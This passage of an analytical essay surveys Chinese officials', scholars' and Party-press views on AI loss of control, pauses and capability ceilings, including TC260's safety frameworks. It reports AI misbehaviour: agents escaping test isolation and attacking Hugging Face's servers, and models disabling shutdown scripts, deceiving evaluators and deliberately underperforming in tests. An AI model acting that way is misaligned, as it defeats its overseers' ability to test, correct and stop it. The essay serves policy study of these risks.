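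In a People's Daily interview from late July 2026, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to press the pause button. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described a cycle in which AI improves itself without further involvement from human engineers, so that nobody could know what level it would reach, and said, "That is a stage that must be avoided." He did not say whether a pause could work.

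This argument assumes only that nobody can predict where an unattended loop would end, not that machines would be conscious or hostile. But the condition about engineers is as loose as the word "assistance" in the Beijing red line, since one person who approves each round without reading it might satisfy the condition. Xue also did not say who should prevent such a loop or how outsiders would know that one had started.

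In April 2026, Zeng and Xue appeared with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, at Senator Sanders's meeting on Capitol Hill. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the four agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and that current assessments may underestimate the risk. They compared the cooperation they wanted to Cold War nuclear arms control.

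Xue's proposals were much more modest than that comparison. He suggested "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers could work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor shared risks. He described Chinese regulation as a process of learning by doing, in which government and industry cooperate and the rules become more specific as the technology changes. That method suits products already on the market but is a poor fit for the unattended loop he wants to avoid, because he says nobody could predict what would follow the first mistake. This account, published by the institute Xue heads, attributes no proposal for a prohibition to either Chinese speaker.

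Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, used stronger language in Beijing the month before. At the China Development Forum, an annual event organised by a State Council research centre, he argued that humans must resolutely prevent AI from acquiring abilities that would put it beyond human control, according to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation (2026). Like the Beijing red lines, his argument addressed what AI is able to do, not only how people use it. But most of his speech was about AI that would raise productivity, create jobs and save energy, and he wanted to turn anxiety about AGI into cooperation between people and machines.

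### Whether anyone can draw the line

In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University in Shanghai rejects the common picture of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence as stages on one continuous path (Yang, 2025). He sees breaks along the way, where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent, and where a superintelligence would become a knower in its own right and a new kind of being. If Yang is right, a ceiling on AI would have a natural place, and a ban on superintelligence wouldn't gradually extend to ordinary products. But inspectors would still need a measurement that shows when a model has crossed a break, which a philosophical distinction does not provide. In July 2026, Yang's group released a report on the risks of the superintelligence age at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (Center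 for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026).

Liu Chong of CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, takes the opposite view. He argued in September 2026 that no single threshold can separate safe AI from unsafe AI, and he proposed graded responses that change with the risk. His premise has considerable merit, because the same model is more dangerous with access to the internet, money and other computers than it is in isolation, so a capability score alone is a poor guide to risk. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, as the March 2023 letter's GPT-4 threshold already has.

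Graded responses work only if officials see the risk changing in time to move up a grade. Yao argues that deception may stop tests from revealing the change, and Xue argues that a self-improving system may pass through the grades faster than anyone can react. Graded responses are also harder to check internationally. Foreign inspectors can look for a training run above an agreed size, but they have little to look for if each government decides for itself how serious the risk has become. Liu's proposal is still compatible with a ceiling in principle, because the top grade could be an order to stop. The dispute would then be over who defines that grade and whether they do so before anyone reaches it.

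In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems to prevent an AI "Chernobyl accident". He argues that regulators who look only at processes and results neglect who is creating the risk. The Party School trains senior officials, but a student's paper does not represent the school's position.

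Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two associate professors at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to the nuclear comparison behind much thinking about limits, including that of the speakers on Capitol Hill. They argue that analysts who group AI with nuclear weapons as "disruptive" technologies overlook how differently the two work and spread, and that analysts who treat China and the United States as a new Soviet–American pair ignore everybody else. They still want AI governed, but with rules fitted to its own characteristics instead of copied from nuclear controls. Their objection to focusing on two countries is weaker for a ceiling than for AI governance in general. Xue Lan said in his July interview that perhaps only China and the United States have the talent and computing power to advance the largest models. If so, an agreement between the two would cover most of what a ceiling is meant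 to stop.

### Applications instead of superintelligence

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks the race is not worth entering. In a September 2025 essay, translated by the newsletter Sinification, he writes that Americans develop AI as Daoist adepts pursue immortality, expecting a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and then improve itself faster and faster (Di, in *China's AI Strategy*). He says China follows the "AI plus" path, in which many firms build specialised systems for mines, ports and hospitals and earn money from customers. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman and American AI to a god that may never appear.

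He bases the strategy on two premises. The first is that AI capability may approach the "singularity" without ever reaching it, so the dream of superintelligence mainly comforts American firms as Chinese competitors catch up. The second is that whoever supplies most of the world will win, so China should subsidise cheap, open-source models abroad, at a loss if necessary. He expects the AI bubble to peak between 2026 and 2030 and then burst.

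Di offers no measurement showing that AI progress is flattening, and his comparison with the dot-com crash is about share prices; the internet itself kept spreading after 2001. His own example also works against the division he draws. He praises a Chinese robotics company whose automated laboratories run and optimise experiments around the clock with little need for researchers. If the same methods were applied to AI design, the practical path would lead towards the self-improvement he mocks. He also admits that DeepSeek and some other Chinese firms are following the Americans into general AI.

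Di does not discuss a ceiling, and his view could support arguments for or against one. If superintelligence is a fantasy, China gives up nothing by promising not to build it. But a government that believed him would see little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent something impossible.

### Limits as an American device

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, urged the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Several Chinese commentators replied that the proposal was really about China. Their best evidence is that Amodei's essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that allegedly train their models on the output of American models.

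Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, told the Party-run Global Times that leading firms want everyone else to slow down when staying ahead becomes difficult, and predicted that none of them would really slow down (Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, dismissed the talk of runaway AI as a story that protects capital and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not brought them an overwhelming lead. Zhang Xiaorong, a technology analyst, argued that a slowdown would turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers (Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026)).

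Zhang's argument is the most substantial of the three. A freeze at the present level favours whoever is ahead, and if it comes with chip controls, the country behind cannot catch up even to the permitted level. Any agreement on a ceiling would have to address this problem. Ma and Li explain why an American executive might exaggerate a danger, but that doesn't show that the danger is unreal. They also treat the American officials who reject a moratorium as part of the same plan to contain China. If calling for a slowdown and refusing one are both evidence of the plan, no American position could count against it. None of the three is identified as a specialist in AI safety, and the paper has a political line of its own.

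Much of the anger concerned the terms of the three executives' plan. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, compared the plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and called for cooperation where neither country can manage the consequences alone. The Foreign Ministry also criticised the proposal. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who warned that no winner could escape the risks of AI. These objections would be much weaker against a limit that China had helped to write and that bound American laboratories equally.

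China Daily's coverage shows how much the terms of a proposed pause matter. In April 2023, a comment it published on the Future of Life Institute's letter said, "It is time that a suspension button is pressed for giant AI systems" (China Daily). The letter asked every laboratory to stop and did not ask for export controls on China. A signed comment and an editorial have different authority, so the contrast does not prove that the newspaper changed its position.

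Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, expresses the same suspicion more calmly. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* (2025) she argues that defining AI risk has become a matter of international competition, in which states and companies promote the accounts that suit them. She does not conclude that the risks are invented. She thinks governments should use the competing definitions to learn about an uncertain technology, and can coordinate better by trying different kinds of governance. Her argument applies to Beijing's definitions as much as to Washington's. However, a ceiling on self-improvement would have to be in place before governments had finished learning.

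### What the surveys asked

Within a week of the March 2023 letter, Zeng Yi's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and a sister organisation, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, had surveyed people in China about it. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports 566 anonymous responses to the online questionnaire, collected by 4 April. Of the respondents, 27.4 per cent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 5.7 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models, while 30.6 per cent were opposed and 29.5 per cent did not believe a pause would be effective.

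Supporters wrote about opaque models, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Opponents wrote that the benefits outweighed the harms, that development and governance could proceed together, or that a real stop was impossible. A few thought the models too weak to worry about.

A second question asked whether an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" should be mandatory for every large model "used in social services". Of all respondents, 90.8 per cent said yes, as did 81.4 per cent of the people who worked on large models, although 45.7 per cent of that group opposed the pause. That group may have been as small as 70 people, the smallest number that would yield both percentages, and the organisers don't describe any method for making the respondents representative. The second question is also much easier to agree with, since it doesn't say what the framework would forbid. Zeng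 had signed the letter, and that June his centre argued that such appeals were not meant to impede AI (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023)).

A year later, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) put similar questions to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, roughly half from each. They recruited from 18 to 20 April 2024 through online forums open only to current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan.

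| Question or statement | Agree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 21 | 43 |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 14 | 61 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 19 | 64 |
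| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 18 | 33 |

Support for a pause was about the same as in 2023, while opposition was higher. This doesn't show that opinion had hardened, because only the first questionnaire included the option of saying that a pause wouldn't work. In the last two rows, half of these students expected AI to surpass human intelligence, but only 17 per cent saw a threat to humanity. Many of them evidently did not accept the inference from one to the other, on which Zeng's argument depends. This is slightly uncertain because the published question was about how worried people were, while the reported figure is the share who agreed.

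Corvino and Li cite American polls from 2023 in which between 51 and 61 per cent supported a pause. Those polls covered adults in general and were taken a year before the Chinese survey, whose respondents were elite students, many of whom may hope to work in the industry. Corvino and Li warn that their results can't be generalised to the wider population, and that respondents, who had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, may have chosen politically safe answers, especially on regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government.

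More recent polls cover the general public, but on other questions. In a 47-country survey by KPMG in 2025, 69 per cent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans (The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026)). According to an essay in Asterisk, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that more than 85 per cent of people in China see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent in the United States. University College London researchers found that fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would make it harder to find a job (South China Morning Post, 2026).

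These figures are weak evidence of whether people would support limits on AI. Someone who likes a medical chatbot and a driverless taxi could still want a ban on superintelligence, and the October 2025 statement was written for such people. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about autonomous driving accidents, which keeps some bad news from the people pollsters survey. It also found parents who trusted AI toys because they assumed the government would not allow harmful ones, so part of the optimism is confidence in regulation. The Asterisk essay adds that in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, enthusiasm for AI may partly be a fear of being left behind.

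## Speeches by leaders and articles in the Party press

China's leaders also fear being left behind in AI. Since April 2025 Xi Jinping has called for both faster AI development and firmer control of AI, often in the same speech, and writers for the Party press have had to explain how the two aims are compatible. These writers disagree more than Xi's consistent wording suggests, especially about whether an AI could have goals of its own.

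### What Xi has said

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Xinhua did not report which risks he meant.

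Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had been more pointed three months earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MIRI quotes him as warning that "reckless competition among countries" would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He objected to the race itself, which is closer to asking for a slowdown than Xi has come. But he proposed "robust rules" discussed under the United Nations and didn't offer any restraint in the meantime.

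Xi spoke about AI twice in July 2026. On the 8th he told a gathering of the country's scientists that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. On the 17th he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a speech that the government released in Chinese and English. He made four points, and the one on innovation came before the one on safety. On safety, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should take seriously both its inherent risks and the secondary risks it sets off. He repeated the 2025 language on monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, and added a purpose, to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

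His next sentence, part of the passage that foreign safety campaigners quote most, opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026) interprets this as a criticism of American bans on exporting advanced chips to China.

Xi raised loss of control near the end, in a sentence that differs between the Chinese and English versions. In the English, AI is advancing at a staggering speed and so "we must" constantly refine measures "to forestall loss of control". The Chinese uses a proportional construction (越是……越要): the faster the technology moves, the more promptly people must perfect the measures against losing control of it. Xi took the speed as given and called for safeguards to keep up. In the same sentence he said that officials must gauge the extent (尺度) of regulation precisely, which can mean avoiding too much as well as too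 little. The English version has only "precise and effective" oversight.

The science ministry's advisers had already put the phrase about human control in their 2021 ethical norms, but Xi was a more senior speaker. MIRI summarises the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is a fair inference, because preparing measures against something implies that it is possible. But Xi did not describe how an escape might happen or how bad it would be. He did not mention superintelligence, AGI or self-improvement, or name any kind of system that people should not build.

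Xi compared AI to a horse, as Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had done in July 2023. Zhang told the Security Council that regulation must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse", and he wanted to be sure that mankind could "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi's horse is a 千里马, a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day. He wants it to run fast and steadily, or in the official English to gallop "with both speed and stability", and does not mention a stop button.

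### Whether a tool can escape

In the Party press, calling AI a "tool" implies a theory of what AI is. Two days before the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be a tool of humans"), a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping (2026). Wen takes from Marx the idea that machines extend human powers and should not come to dominate people. Wen argues that AI remains "materialized labor and an extension of human intellect", however large the computing cluster.

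This theory leads Wen to worry about social dangers, namely that algorithms will distribute information, resources and opportunities by rules that ordinary people can neither understand nor question, and that people will come to see themselves as data. The proposed remedies are legislation, ethics reviews from research through to use, accountability for companies and better public understanding of AI. These concerns and remedies are compatible with very capable AI as long as people keep making the decisions, and they have little to do with a system that takes decisions away from people.

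In June, *Qiushi*'s website had posted an essay from its sister magazine 《红旗文稿》 that uses nearly the same sentence about materialised labour and applies it more bluntly. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) writes that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box, and has no independent consciousness or moral responsibility. He lists panic about "machines replacing humans" among the misconceptions that could cause serious strategic misjudgement if left uncorrected, though this panic may be about jobs as much as survival. He focuses on China's dependence on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips and its habit of following other countries' innovations.

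Even if AI lacks consciousness and moral responsibility, as Yang argues, it doesn't follow that people can always stop it. A system needs neither to do damage in pursuit of an objective. Not everyone published in the Party press shares Yang's premise. In January, People's Daily (2026) had printed Zeng Yi's view that a superintelligence might well be self-aware.

The gap became hard to ignore in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary on the case, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should carry the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"). Zhong Yan (2026) opens it by declaring that what humanity had long worried about had finally happened.

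Zhong's account follows OpenAI's disclosure. The company was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. To measure the upper limit of their abilities, researchers relaxed the safety restrictions but kept the models off the open internet. The models broke out of the isolation, identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material about the test, and found a way to control its servers remotely. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. Later findings by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, weaken this comparison. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

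Zhong then explains why models without malice can still be dangerous, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI told only to make paperclips, which turns the whole planet into them. A strong enough system that keeps pursuing one goal and has enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a route its designers never imagined. Checking that everything the system says is safe would therefore not show that its eventual actions are safe. This argument explains how people could lose control of AI while keeping the Marxist premise that it is a tool without a will of its own.

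Zhong quotes other people on how likely that is. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk thinks AGI could threaten human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replies that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who are worried, writing that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

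Zhong nevertheless concludes with governance, arguing that humanity must on no account refuse to develop or use AI and should speed up regulation alongside development. In Zhong's view, Europe regulates so strictly that it hurts innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays so little attention to safety that AI is very likely to "derail", as the attack on Hugging Face illustrates. Zhong also asks the world's leading AI companies to advance research prudently, fit their models with the necessary guardrails and limit what agents may decide.

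Blaming American policy is the weakest step in Zhong's argument. The attack began when isolation failed during one laboratory's test, and Zhong gives no reason to think that a Chinese laboratory's isolation would have held against the same models. A reader persuaded by the first half of the commentary could ask why Chinese companies should go on to build models that strong. Zhong doesn't raise the question and still asks the companies to advance, though prudently.

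### "Intelligence explosion" in November

*Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, the warning describes a very fast rise in AI's abilities, goals that diverge from human expectations, and a danger to human survival.

The second part departs most from the July commentaries. The models Zhong described pursued a goal that people had given them, and the remedy was to choose sensible goals and grant narrow permissions, which regulators can require and companies can carry out. Sensible goals would not help much if an AI developed its own during an intelligence explosion, and the permissions would have been written for a system that no longer existed. The natural way to prevent this is to avoid starting the explosion, but the article does not draw that conclusion and asks for no slowdown.

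"Intelligence explosion" fits the rest of the sentence better than "intelligence burst" as a translation of 智能爆发. "Burst" is a looser reading that could refer to the rapid progress of the whole industry, in which case the article would contain nothing against self-improving AI in particular. But the claim about survival would then be rather exaggerated, since few people think rapid progress in chatbots and factory robots endangers humanity.

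Matt Sheehan's judgement that this is the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet holds up fairly well against earlier statements. In July, Zhong attributed the warning about human survival to Musk, and did so on the website, whereas in November the journal gave the warning in its own name. Zeng's language in People's Daily, also an organ of the Central Committee, was at least as strong, but the newspaper presented it as a scientist's opinion in a dialogue. Sheehan's claim is therefore best understood as being about who gave the warning.

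The article's content also supports reading it as the journal's view and not as a shift in policy, because it gives a warning but no instruction for ministries to carry out. The date is suggestive, because the leadership might well publish such a piece just before the summit if it wanted to prepare officials for an agreement with Washington on AI guardrails. It might equally have published the article as background for a subject already on the agenda. The first explanation will look much more likely if the November language reappears in a speech by Xi or a Central Committee document.

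### Chen Yixin and the rival outside

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about different dangers in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2026, seven months before the article on the intelligence explosion. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six kinds of threat he described: subversion backed from abroad, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and technological competition between great powers. AI falls mainly under the last. According to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026), Chen presented AI's military uses as a key front in that competition.

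Chen's September article appeared on a Sunday, the day after Dario Amodei called on the leading laboratories to slow down. Mint reports that Chen called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and treated it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He listed dangers of AI and described them as worst when foreign adversaries exploit them.

This way of ranking dangers makes a slowdown look reckless, because each month of delay leaves China more exposed to rivals that do not slow down. Mint gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws automatically. Beijing responded to its release with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it.

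The same logic could lead to a limit, but only a mutual one. A minister who fears what American AI can do to Chinese power grids would benefit from an agreement that stopped American laboratories at a known point, if he could verify it. Chen doesn't make this argument, and a security service is unlikely to be the first to trust an inspection. But his list gives reasons for China not to stop alone, which are not in themselves reasons to reject a mutual limit.

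The table places the main texts on the four-step scale from naming a risk to accepting a binding limit.

| Text | Main danger | Furthest position |
|---|---|---|
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Unspecified new risks | Calling for control |
| Xi in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Calling for control |
| Wen Ping in *Qiushi*, 15 July 2026 | Algorithms that dominate people | Calling for control |
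| Zhong Yan on *Qiushi*'s website, 24 July 2026 | Agents pursuing a goal past their limits | Calling for control |
| Chen Yixin, September 2026 | Foreign adversaries using AI | Naming a risk |
| *Qiushi*, 16 November 2026 | AI with its own goals, human survival | Naming a risk |

The strongest warning is at the lowest level. Chen fits there slightly awkwardly because he calls for action, though not for oversight of the AI itself.

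### One sentence for speed and restraint

These writers can all appeal to the same official formula, 统筹发展和安全, usually translated as balancing or coordinating development and security. 统筹 means planning things together as a whole. In Shanghai, Xi used a variant, 发展和安全并重, which gives development and security equal weight. The official English version, in which China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", omits the equal weighting, so foreign readers see only the emphasis on safety.

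The formula gives no rule for choosing between development and security. Officials can therefore quote Xi accurately to justify either subsidising a new data centre or delaying a model's release. The image of the horse likewise calls for both "fast" and "steadily" without quantifying either.

Two days after the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*'s website commentator (2026), in *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, went further and argued that speed and stability help each other. The commentator wrote that AI development would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability, and that clear rules make innovation less uncertain and give companies the confidence to invest. This is often true of ordinary products. A hospital, for example, is more likely to buy certified diagnostic software. The risks the commentator listed were also ordinary ones: biased algorithms, filter bubbles, the abuse of data, and wider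 gaps in development. The commentator did not mention Xi's remark about loss of control, although the whole piece explained his speech.

A ceiling on superintelligence would bring speed and stability into conflict. AI development could proceed at any speed below the ceiling, but at the ceiling somebody would have to give up further speed for good. The doctrine holds that speed and stability always support each other, so it does not help with that decision, but it does not forbid giving up speed either. Zeng Yi invoked the same formula in January and concluded that it would be better to slow down slightly.

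Two key words are also ambiguous. 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against enemies, so it covers both Zhong's runaway agents and Chen's foreign spies. In Xi's speech, 可控 ("controllable") refers to keeping AI under human control, but in Yang Jianlei's essay it is part of 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), the standard phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. If Beijing told an official to make AI more controllable, the official could respond by testing models for dangerous behaviour or by buying Chinese chips.

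*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its own control. Chinese regulators already require chatbots to echo the Party's positions, according to Mint. A superintelligence that nobody could correct would threaten that control more than any dissident could, so the leadership has a reason to limit it that is unrelated to Western arguments about alignment. But the wish to keep control is also a reason for the state to hold the most capable systems itself.

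The formula has one component that officials are not supposed to compromise on, the "bottom line" (底线). Xi used the word in Shanghai when he asked for a stronger bottom line of security, which is translated as "the line of security" in the English text. He did not define the line, but a ceiling would fit into Party language if someone with enough authority declared that building an uncontrollable AI crosses it.

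## Governance documents, laws and standards

Xi left the bottom line undefined, so a definition would have to come from the regulators, standards committees and legislators who turn his phrases into documents. A document that capped AI capabilities would need a threshold, a body to decide whether a developer had crossed it, and a consequence for crossing it. Chinese officials have written a good deal about AI escaping human control, but mostly in non-binding guidance. Their binding rules mainly cover products on the market and place few limits on the research that could produce a self-improving system.

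### The safety framework, 2024 to 2026

The most detailed guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, has published a version every September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read its 2025 framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the yearly updates help the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence over AI policy.

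The first version of the framework, from 2024, treated AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control as a future danger. It also treated self-awareness in AI as possible, as Zeng Yi later did. It did not include self-improvement.

The 2025 version added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, which could occur before the AI acquired resources, replicated itself and sought power, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. In the 2024 scenario, regulators could look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying itself to another server, but after a leap, even recent tests would reveal little about what the system can do. The passage does not give a cause for the leap. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate, but a new training method or a much larger training run could also produce one.

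TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has already shown a self-accelerating tendency, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise autonomously and improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升). It asks whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what humans can foresee and control, and concludes that this needs "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕).

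This statement is significant because it comes from a body working under a regulator and says that recursive self-improvement has begun. It appeared on 14 September, two months before *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion. But the drafters don't define the term or give evidence for the claim in the preface. The term could cover anything from a model that learns from its own answers to a system that designs its successor, and only the second would worry most people who want a ceiling. The sentence names a risk, but "attention and vigilance" requires nothing in particular from a laboratory and doesn't commit anyone to a limit.

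Elsewhere, the 2026 text describes some of what had been a future scenario as a present defect of AI models. Under "behaviour that departs from expectations", it says that a model pursuing a task may acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse its users' instructions. The entry does not include self-copying.

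A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep running after users told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In another case, a model trying to improve its test score escaped its isolation and broke into a real external system. The box doesn't name OpenAI, but the last example closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

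The framework acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations, a problem because evaluation is one of its main remedies. Andrew Yao's remark about deceptive models raises the same difficulty. TC260's principles commit China to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks and call for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, but they don't call on developers to stop because of this difficulty.

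The 2026 framework distinguishes between agents that misbehave and AI that escapes human control altogether. It classifies escape as a "derivative" risk, one that arises from AI's wider effects on society, alongside its effects on culture, ethics and the environment. In the Chinese edition, the countermeasures for all derivative risks take up about one page, while the appendix on managing AI agents takes up about nine. This is reasonable for a committee that writes technical standards, because engineers know how to restrict an agent's permissions and nobody has a tested procedure for containing a superintelligence. But it leaves the framework with the least practical advice on the danger a ceiling is meant to prevent.

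The framework also describes how self-improvement could fail. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text or images that other models have produced. According to TC260, adding unfiltered synthetic data to training sets in successive rounds can amplify errors, lose rare information and even make a model worse. A loop of AI systems training AI systems might therefore degrade instead of accelerating. The framework does not assess which outcome is more likely, and better filtering could remove much of the problem.

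### What TC260 wants developers to do

The 2024 framework recommended that developers carry out ethics reviews, protect training data, run regular safety tests and keep detailed reports. It also said that AI used in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety should have emergency controls. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* described the framework as non-binding.

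One of the 2024 recommendations to the authorities came closer to a limit on AI capability. It proposed registration for AI systems whose computing power or reasoning ability reached "a certain threshold" (一定阈值), or that served particular industries. Chinese and Western scientists had asked for something similar at Ditchley Park a year earlier. But the recommendation gave no figure for the threshold, and registered systems could still become more capable.

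The 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework introduced principles for grading risk and a finer classification of risks, with measures for each stage of an AI system's life, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Developers are meant to assess how risky a system is and then apply measures to match. The same version added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

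The 2026 version of the framework grades systems by the setting in which people use them, their level of intelligence and the scale of their use. Level of intelligence is the closest of the three to a measure of capability. Because it is combined with the other two, a modest chatbot with 300 million users might receive a higher grade than a far more capable research system used by only 50 engineers in a laboratory. The research system would be the likelier source of an intelligence explosion. A grading system designed to enforce a ceiling on capability would have to let capability alone put a system in the top grade.

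OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary on the framework, reports that the grading has five levels and that detailed rules for each industry will come later. It says the appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. People should approve high-risk operations, and operators should cancel a retired agent's credentials and clear any leftover processes. The commentary compares this to personnel management and argues that China regulates what AI does, while the American debate focuses on how powerful a model is.

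The comparison is slightly oversimplified, since the Chinese grading also considers intelligence. But it describes the practical advice well and shows a real obstacle to a ceiling on capability. Such a ceiling would have to stop some systems before anyone had seen them misbehave, while rules about conduct apply once an agent is running.

Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, according to the state broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the broadcaster that checking would combine company self-assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, said that China still lacked routine specialist testing for contaminated training data,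 back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

Spot checks are of little use if regulators have no reliable test, so Wang's admission is evidence that the system is not ready to enforce a ceiling. But the institutions it relies on already exist and could take on more demanding work. Outlook India notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

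The framework has some indirect force. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that it is a guide and not a mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a ruler when they supervise companies. He added that companies that follow it will earn more trust from consumers. A Chinese company would also be unwise to ignore a document its regulator commissioned. But because the framework sets no specific limit, regulators can only use it to compare how careful companies are.

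The 2026 principles describe promoting innovation in AI as the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk as the "starting point and end point" of governance. They say companies should have room to make and correct mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials under official supervision. OhmyNews reports that participants could be exempt from liability under certain conditions. This approach suits a new medical product, where doctors can stop the trial, but the first mistake in an experiment with recursive self-improvement might be hard to correct.

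TC260's list of safety risks includes "individual countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. By this definition, an agreement with Washington that limited advanced AI but left American chip controls in place would still leave one of the listed risks unresolved.

### Human control and the right to develop

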